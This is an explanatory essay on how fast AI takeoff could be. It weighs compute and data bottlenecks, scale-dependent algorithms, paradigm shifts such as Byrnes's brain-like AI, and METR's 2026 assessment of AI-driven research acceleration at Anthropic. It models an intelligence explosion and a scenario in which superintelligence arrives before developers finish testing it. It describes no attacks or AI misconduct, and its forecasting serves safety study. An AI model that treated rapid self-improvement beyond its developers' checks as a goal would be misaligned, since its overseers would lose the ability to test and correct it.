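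The same assumption makes the pessimistic estimate hard to reconcile with history. A fixed ratio means each company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. If extra researchers couldn't make up for the lack of additional experiments, research input was flat for a decade, yet software efficiency kept improving about threefold a year. Steady progress from flat input would mean ideas weren't getting harder to find. Software would then keep improving at its old pace on fixed chips, without an explosion or a slowdown.

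Whitfill returned to the question in 2026 with Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, and seven other economists. Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a σ. They ask how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because any bottleneck will show up in that number. Progress sustains itself if

r × (rise in research effort per point) × (points gained per 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency) > 1

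They put r at 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, and the last term at 6.5. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per index point. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff went from no benefit to the fourfold speed-up they reported in a survey over that range, their speed-up grew by about 9% per point.

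The 9% is probably too high as a measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think that staff overestimated their speed-up, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. The figure also comes from a company whose experiment compute was still growing. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note presenting the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any single bottleneck and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

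Better evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the staff alone added almost no progress, σ would be low.

A bottleneck in experiments also lasts only while the chip supply is fixed. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets AI speed up other kinds of research, and economic growth funds more of that research. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. So a low σ might turn a software explosion that takes months into a broader one that takes years.

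### Algorithms that need scale

Fixed compute could also make algorithmic discoveries less valuable. Earlier estimates implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions were responsible.

Researchers took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token)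 brings the total to about 76.

To explain the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a loss that small models reach easily to 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves gives 77-fold for 2017 training runs and 352-fold for 2023 runs. Switching from an older scaling rule, which made models too large for their data, to the Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the moves to Transformers and to the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

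This is a long extrapolation from very small models, and the tests leave out data. The main result is fairly robust, though, because the two changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain when the researchers made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson's guest post for Epoch AI, describes another small-scale test with a similar result, from the University of Chicago's XLab. In a small model, the changes that don't depend on scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. If the most important advances improve results only in large training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips may fail to notice them.

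Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if compute had not grown. With training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold as compute actually grew. That is about half the progress on a log scale, and almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, a one-time invention that can't be repeated in a future explosion. Halving the growth of software efficiency would halve r.

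Davidson's correction of about a quarter is smaller because he assumes that companies measure gains soon after new algorithms appear. All his numbers are made up. Suppose mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as compute-efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as compute-efficient at 10^25. If a company discovers it while its runs are still small but measures the benefit only after scaling up to 10^25, it records a 4-fold gain, most of which came from the extra compute.

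A company that compares this year's algorithms with last year's makes a smaller error. Davidson's example makes this comparison at two amounts of compute. With 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 algorithms produce a model that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match, a gain of 3.3. With 10^25 FLOP, the size of the 2025 training run, they produce a model that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match. This gain of 2.5 excludes the effect of scale.

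More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further. In three months, a company has about a quarter of the year's new algorithms to test and about a quarter of the year's growth in compute, so each quarterly comparison has about a sixteenth of the bias of a yearly one. Four quarterly comparisons together have about a quarter of that bias, and with the same invented numbers the correction to r is only about 7%.

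Davidson's argument is persuasive for figures that companies calculate this way, and he guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from such comparisons. But the threefold figure behind many published estimates of r comes from a curve fitted to more than a decade of models, so the small correction may not apply to it. Two months earlier, Davidson had suggested that progress might be half as fast with fixed compute, which he said could very plausibly block a software explosion. With the earlier OpenAI input figures, r is about 0.5 if we use the threefold rate and the large correction, and about 1.5 if we use the tenfold rate and the small one.

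In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. With compute and human labour fixed, an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs. Companies could considerably reduce uncertainty about the rate by publishing Davidson's second calculation, in which new algorithms are tested at the old scale.

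Past algorithms may also have needed large training runs because companies were looking for ones that worked at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company expecting larger training runs has little reason to search for methods that get the most out of small ones. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to search for them, as some academic labs already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether many such methods exist.

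There might also be more to discover in a later explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, an explosion that begins when runs reach 10^32 FLOP could use methods that don't help at 10^27. Forethought's notes therefore treat scale dependence as an argument that can go either way. It makes an explosion on today's chips less likely, but it also means forecasters can infer less from past rates of progress about an explosion on a much larger stock of chips.

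### Better data counted as better software

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. He regards even reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because it needed base models good enough to earn some reward.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the gains from better text from the gains from better training recipes. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

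These proportions may not hold in frontier models. Poor text takes up much of a small model's limited capacity but does little harm to a large one. Patel and Han also think the main value of better training recipes was to make huge runs possible without failures, a benefit that small runs can't show. The test may also overstate the contribution of better data, since web text filtered for educational value helps models answer multiple-choice questions.

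The effect on r could still be large. In the experiment, recipes alone improved efficiency 1.24-fold a year, and recipes and data together 1.57-fold. Measured in logarithms, recipes account for a little under half of the combined gain. If data stopped improving during a software explosion and research on recipes continued as before, r would fall by about half. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes one month, a 1,000-fold gain takes about six months with an r of 1.2 and about 14 years with an r of 0.6.

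If compute stops growing, software progress depends heavily on whether AI can keep making better data. Much of the past gain from better data came from filtering, which only selects from text people have already written. Most of the newer collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl. Developers have since paid experts for demonstrations and built training tasks from existing software, but these methods also rely on skill that people already have.

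In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that progress gets harder once the data has to be better than anything a top expert could supply. AI would then have to create the data, for instance by repeating the cycle of long reasoning and retraining that Toby Ord described, or by designing tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Davidson argues that this slows every step by a similar proportion and so does not change r. If each doubling takes 50% longer and r is 1.2, the 1,000-fold gain takes about nine months instead of six, and progress still accelerates.

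Davidson expects a similar slowdown when AI invents new methods. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. No such material would exist for the Transformer's successor, so AI might be worse at using its own inventions than at using human ones. AI could write the material itself, but that would take work. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

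The weak point is the assumption that improving the data keeps taking proportionally the same effort. This seems reasonable where a program can check the results, because harder problems are easy to generate and the check stays reliable. It is less clear for choosing research directions. If AI can't reliably tell an excellent decision from a good one, each improvement in data may be harder to obtain than the last, and r would fall. Having models think for longer to produce better data also uses the same fixed supply of chips as experiments, so a data shortage would leave less compute for experiments.

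Some data work does suit automated researchers well. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's point that many past improvements came from trying a different mix of text, training a model on it and checking the score. Automated researchers could run thousands of such tests, so this kind of progress might speed up a great deal before useful human text runs out.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how far software can improve at a fixed small scale. Volunteers try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules also fix the training text. Improvements therefore can't come from larger training runs or better data. Experiments take minutes, so compute for testing ideas is hardly scarce.

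According to *Recursive self-improvement*, an investor's newsletter post, code that Karpathy released in early 2024 needed 45 minutes, and volunteers had cut the record to 3 minutes by January 2025. It then stayed near 3 minutes until July. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This rate is close to the usual estimate of threefold a year for the whole field, and much faster than Gundlach's experiments would suggest for small models.

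The results differ partly because the speedrun measures time, which rewards code that makes better use of a particular chip, while Gundlach's team counted arithmetic operations. If a chip runs at half its theoretical speed, better code can at most double that speed. The contest also has a fixed target. Getting a small model to a modest loss in three minutes instead of six doesn't show that anyone could train a much better model with the original 45 minutes of compute, which is what a software explosion would require. Nobody has measured the volunteers' effort, so the record can't be used to estimate r.

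Researchers at METR have also used the speedrun to compare AI agents with people. They estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% reduction in training time. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find very little more by searching longer. This is evidence against an explosion driven simply by running more copies of the agents METR tested. A more capable agent might find improvements that these agents couldn't, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

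### What flatter pretraining returns change

Flatter pretraining returns weaken the feedback loop before any of these limits applies. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in software efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in training compute. Their figure of 6.5 works out to 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, but GPT-4.5's tenfold increase brought at most 11.4 points. At that lower rate, research effort would have to rise by about 20% per point to sustain acceleration, compared with 15% at theirs.

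Diminishing returns to pretraining make scale dependence a more serious limit on software progress. If larger training runs bring disappointing results, companies have less reason to do them. Without those runs, companies miss the extra compute savings that their existing algorithms would bring at larger scale, and the chance to discover algorithms that work only at that scale. A software explosion would then start from smaller training runs, with fewer useful algorithms within reach.

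The shortage of experiment compute does not get worse and may ease. Companies that stop enlarging their final training runs can use more of their chips for research. Frontier-sized experiments also stop requiring more compute, which matters most if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right.

How tightly data limits software progress depends on why returns to pretraining have flattened. If good human text is running out, AI researchers will have to start manufacturing better data earlier, with less human material to build on. If large training runs failed or cost too much, the data limit is no tighter than before.

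## Do new paradigms make progress more discontinuous?

GATE, the AI Futures Model and the equations for a software-only intelligence explosion all describe developers getting more out of broadly the same kind of AI. None of them has a term for the invention of a different kind. Some researchers think such an invention will determine how fast takeoff goes, and a few of them expect takeoff to be very sudden.

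### The argument for a jump

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic method of building AI, such as training a Transformer on text and then on tasks. If the current paradigm stops turning compute into useful ability before AI reaches full automation, further progress will need a different method. The new method would do worse than the old one at first, so it would attract little money or attention. But it wouldn't have to wait for hardware, because companies have already built huge data centres for the old method. If it improved quickly, it could surpass the old method and then humans before anyone had prepared.

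For example, say the old method scores 100 on some measure of ability and gains 5 points a year, while a new one scores 10 and doubles its score every six months. After 18 months the new method scores 80 and the old one 107.5, so most people still ignore the new one. Six months later the new method scores 160 and the old one 110.

Neither method's score jumped in this example. The best available score followed the old method until the curves crossed, after about 21 months, and then turned sharply upwards. So a new method isn't enough to make progress discontinuous. Its curve also has to be very steep near human level, and the method has to be of little use before then.

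### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defends both conditions in *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, and that a learning algorithm closer to the brain's will reach it instead.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution has had little time to change them since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists and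 that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Byrnes's guess implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten Nvidia H100 chips at full speed could do in a little over three weeks. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even after allowing for better algorithms since then, the difference equals around 20 years of progress at the pace Davidson assumed.

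Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years of research that AI does over the same stretch in *AI 2027*. He expects the transition to take between zero and two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

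He expects so little warning because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model learns much of what people know by imitating their text, so it becomes useful early. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. He thinks that by the time it could do work that language models can't, it would already have overcome anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence. Once it learned as well as a person, developers could make it larger and faster, and run copies that share what they learn.

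The takeoff in Byrnes's scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027*, takeoff is fast because effort grows faster than difficulty. In Byrnes's scenario, the difficulty is low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary effort is enough for a fast takeoff.

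One objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas are rarely overlooked, but points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Another objection is that language models will find the new paradigm themselves, which would make it part of the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes expects the models to help only as ordinary software tools do.

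In February 2026 Byrnes added an argument from history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He asks whether people working with a given method soon get close to the best it can do, or spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that add up to a huge gain. If they get close quickly, a new paradigm won't go through a long period of improvement after it first works. His test case is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but, seven years later, cost about 600 times less to train. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, hardware-specific tuning for 2.5 and better learning algorithms for only 5. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and he hasn't checked whether image recognition followed the same pattern. In July 2026 he added a note to the original post saying that any long tail of improvements in language models came from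 their reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like AI would need much less of both.

He had also clarified in June that he doesn't expect language models to stop improving. Chess programs also get stronger every year without becoming able to do anything else. This makes his view harder to test, because rising benchmark scores don't contradict it. To contradict it, a language model would have to do something he thinks it can't, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

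The brain is good evidence that a much better learning algorithm is possible, but weaker evidence about how suddenly one would arrive. Byrnes bases his compute figure on his own views about what the brain calculates, and doesn't defend the figure in the post. If it's too low by a factor of a million, only the largest companies could do the training, and they would probably sell weaker versions along the way to pay for the work.

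### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever also thinks people are proof that a better way of learning exists, but he expects it to arrive less suddenly. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He said companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment because they knew more data and compute would give them a better model, whereas a research team might not come up with a good idea. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

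He thinks current models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks the models resemble the first. Evolution may have prepared people for walking and seeing, but hardly for mathematics or coding. People learn mathematics and coding quickly too, so he suspects they have a better learning method than models do.

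Ilya Sutskever doesn't think finding this method will require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. So the discovery could easily come from a company outside the leading few, such as his own, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion.

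Sutskever expects an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, close to Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25". He told Patel that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This view is nearly the same as Byrnes's position on language models.

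The two differ over what happens next. Sutskever imagines an AI like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job by doing it. He expects developers to release it gradually. He also thinks several companies will have such systems at about the same time, because the first release will show the others that something different is possible. He thinks very rapid economic growth might follow, but finds its speed hard to predict because different parts of the world move at different speeds. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases the new kind of AI, possibly before its developers finish testing it.

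Much of this disagreement is about how long a fast learner needs to learn something. Byrnes assumes that AI can train at least 100 times faster than a person, so a year's study would take under four days. That is plausible for subjects an AI can learn from books and code, but much less so for jobs in which it has to wait weeks to see how a patient or a customer responds. A new learner could therefore transform software research almost at once and still take years to spread through the rest of the economy.

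### The case for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made what became the standard argument against a jump. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy, and the better one would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. Because the argument doesn't depend on language models, it also applies to a new paradigm.

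Christiano also replied to the example of chimpanzees and people. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a small change in what it favoured could produce a sudden gain. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they are less likely to leave such a gain unexploited.

Greenblatt applied this reasoning to Byrnes's scenario in a comment on the post. He argued that someone will train a weaker and far less efficient version on a large cluster before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Suppose the finished algorithm needs 10^22 FLOP and its efficiency had been improving tenfold a year. Four years earlier, the same result would have taken 10^26 FLOP, a training run that a leading company could already have carried out. The company would therefore train a superintelligence long before anyone could do so on a gaming card,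 and less capable versions would be doing part of its research before that.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make early versions useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because he thinks someone who automatically repeated whatever they had heard in a similar situation would understand less. Greenblatt replies that developers only have to find some way to use the data, which needn't be the brain's way. AlphaGo Master supports Greenblatt's view, since it started from human games and still far surpassed people at Go.

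Go also gives a rough idea of how wide the human range is. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaGo Zero's training compute improved its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured among human players. Going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the world champion would then take about 30 to 300 times the compute. A developer that relied on increasing its compute 3.5-fold a year would need 2.7 to 4.6 years to do this. But a developer that had tried the new method on 1% of its chips could cover most or all of the distance at once by moving the rest over to it. At the 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase that Greenblatt expects for AI in general, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the compute, which is more than most companies would have in reserve.

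Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, developers might find a few, build something valuable, and spend years on the others. A third replied that people who copy a finished machine don't follow the order in which its inventors improved it. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Both are right, because researchers who reverse-engineer the brain could see a sudden jump in capability, while those who improve AI by trial and error, as most do, should get useful intermediate versions.

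Competition is another reason to expect continuity. If many people are looking for a better method, someone is likely to notice a promising one while it is still weak. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded researchers looking for alternatives despite little hard evidence that scaling will stop working. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks leading companies already have proposals for new methods and would try them within months of progress stalling. He expects a new method to start about where language models stop and to improve at about the same rate.

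Sutskever's account of the industry weakens this argument. He says scaling led everybody to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. A hundred teams working on the same approach are not much more likely than one team to notice a very different approach.

### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in nearly 40 historical technology trends. It found ten events that each produced, in a single step, more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

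Large jumps do happen, but probably less often than in this sample, because AI Impacts chose many of its trends after somebody had suggested them as likely examples of jumps. Some of the ten events also needed no new principle. For example, the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span in 1931 because New York was willing to pay for such a large bridge.

Whether progress looks discontinuous can depend on the measure. With nuclear weapons, the energy released per kilogram of explosive rose by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, a brain-like algorithm could enormously increase ability per unit of compute while the best system built so far improved only modestly, because early versions were small.

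The closest comparison within AI is probably AlexNet, which replaced hand-designed image recognition with deep learning. The best error rate in the yearly ImageNet competition fell from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16% in 2012. That was roughly four years of progress in one year, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although the earlier trend is based on only two years of results.

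### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models are a more recent test, because they introduced a new way of training while OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. ECI scores made a small jump when these models appeared, then rose faster than before. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 6 points above the old trend extended from GPT-4o, a gain equal to one year of progress at the earlier rate. By December 2025, faster growth had widened that lead by another 9 points.

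Individual tests showed much larger jumps. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1 solved 74%. A forecaster who followed only that exam would have seen a discontinuity. But o1's approach had a cruder predecessor, as Christiano would predict. Google researchers showed in 2022 that models do better at mathematics when prompted to write out their steps.

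Reasoning models are evidence for Alexander's view that a new method starts where the old one leaves off, though progress then became more than twice as fast instead of continuing at the same rate. They were useful from the first day because they kept the Transformer, the pretraining and everything the model had learned from human text. They're poor evidence about Byrnes's scenario, because a brain-like AI would inherit none of that.

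The Transformer was a bigger change, and its effects took years to appear. The largest model in the 2017 paper took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took a million times more. Alexander argues that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies wouldn't have to repeat this for the next method because they already have the chips. That should make the next paradigm change faster than the last, even if the idea behind it is no better. However, a method that works on a few chips often fails on thousands, and engineers would still have to fix it.

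### Paradigm changes in a takeoff model

A modeller can represent a new paradigm as a jump in effective compute, a change in its growth rate, or an event that ends a stall at an unknown time. These options have very different effects on takeoff. In the table, AI has to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and AI does not help with research.

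| What happens halfway through the gap | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 years |
| A new method adds two orders of magnitude at once | 4 years |
| A new method doubles the growth rate | 6 years |
| Progress stops for 8 years, then resumes at the old rate | 16 years |
| Progress stops for 8 years, but chips improve by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year | 12 years |

In the last row, takeoff is slow overall but its second half is sudden. The stall makes the transition four years longer than if nothing had changed, but developers then have enough hardware to cross the second half of the gap almost at once. The average speed alone would not show this jump. This result depends on companies continuing to buy chips while their AI isn't improving. Sutskever thinks companies using a stalled method could still have "stupendous revenue", though maybe not profits. If investors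 lost interest, developers would have less hardware when the new method arrived, and the jump would be smaller.

AI would shorten the stall. In the simplified version of Davidson's model, AI that can do 60% of the work makes research 2.5 times as fast, so an eight-year search would take 3.2 years. But that holds only if AI is as good at helping to find new paradigms as it is at improving existing ones, and Byrnes denies that it is.

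The arrival time is the most uncertain part. Alexander estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance that the next one is still missing after another t years is

T / (T + t)

Language models and the Transformer are about nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big advance is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes less than three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes less than about five. He uses these figures to argue that even if AI needs a new paradigm to match people, we shouldn't dismiss the possibility that it will do so in the next few years.

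The same formula also gives a 25% chance that another advance like the Transformer will take more than 27 years. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly. Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, since AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI itself can help. But an advance as big as the Transformer might not be enough to reach human-level AI. One commenter on Byrnes's post gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years if language models fizzle out, whereas Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of a Transformer-sized advance in that time.

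Allowing for new paradigms can make a forecast much less certain while barely changing its average. Suppose a modeller gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough and takeoff lasts 8 years, a 20% chance that a jump shortens it to 4, and a 20% chance that a stall extends it to 16. The average is 8.8 years, close to the 8 years expected from current methods alone, but the longest takeoff is four times the shortest. Worse returns to pretraining would make the first case less likely and the other two more likely, unless developers had other ways to keep improving their existing models.

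## Measured acceleration of AI research in 2026

The models covered so far all depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters mostly had to guess because the data were held inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first direct attempt by an outside group to measure this effect at a leading developer.

### What METR examined

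METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. One of the most useful facts it learned about each model was when most Anthropic employees could start using it, because a model can speed up research before its public release.

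METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full version would have had to make difficult judgments.

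METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The redactions are a bigger problem because, although outsiders can dispute the published scores, they have to trust METR on most of its case about what caused the acceleration.

### How much faster progress became

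METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
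| AECI growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so takeoff can speed up even if training runs don't grow any faster than before. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so most of the gain presumably came from people working with AI.

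All of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in METR's *Notes* in August 2026, Cunningham and his METR colleague Nate Rush examined whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in public records for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer to useful research than benchmark scores are. However, the count can rise just because more people are searching, and public records leave out the algorithms that companies keep secret.

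### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of around ten. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

Cotra first splits the growth of effective compute into software efficiency and training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If overall growth doubles while training compute keeps its old pace, software has to supply 1.5 times the old total instead of half of it, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the growth, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are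 both uncertain.

Next, she allows for experiments, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

When experiment compute follows its old trend, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary increase might be about tenfold after several months, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

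Cotra compares the "tenfold" effect to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinking, reading and talking at that speed. She means something stronger than a team ten times as large, because people working together often get in each other's way or have to wait for one another.

The middle step is the most fragile. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, labour would have an exponent of one-third, and the same speed-up would require 8 to 27 times the labour. If extra labour were as poor a substitute for compute as the figure for American manufacturing suggests, the speed-up would require about 5 to 26 times the labour.

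### Whether researchers are really ten times as fast

Anthropic's employees say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. There are good reasons to discount their estimate. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little information about the level of risk. In METR's own survey of AI users that month, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

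Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which predates METR's assessment, defines the claim more carefully. A fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought even that was very unlikely at the time.

The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output gives another estimate, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their total output depends equally on code and everything else. An eightfold increase in code then raises output by

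8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would fall further if AI writes longer programs than people do for the same purpose. If half the code that engineers now contribute were padding, the true increase in code would be fourfold and the gain in output only twofold.

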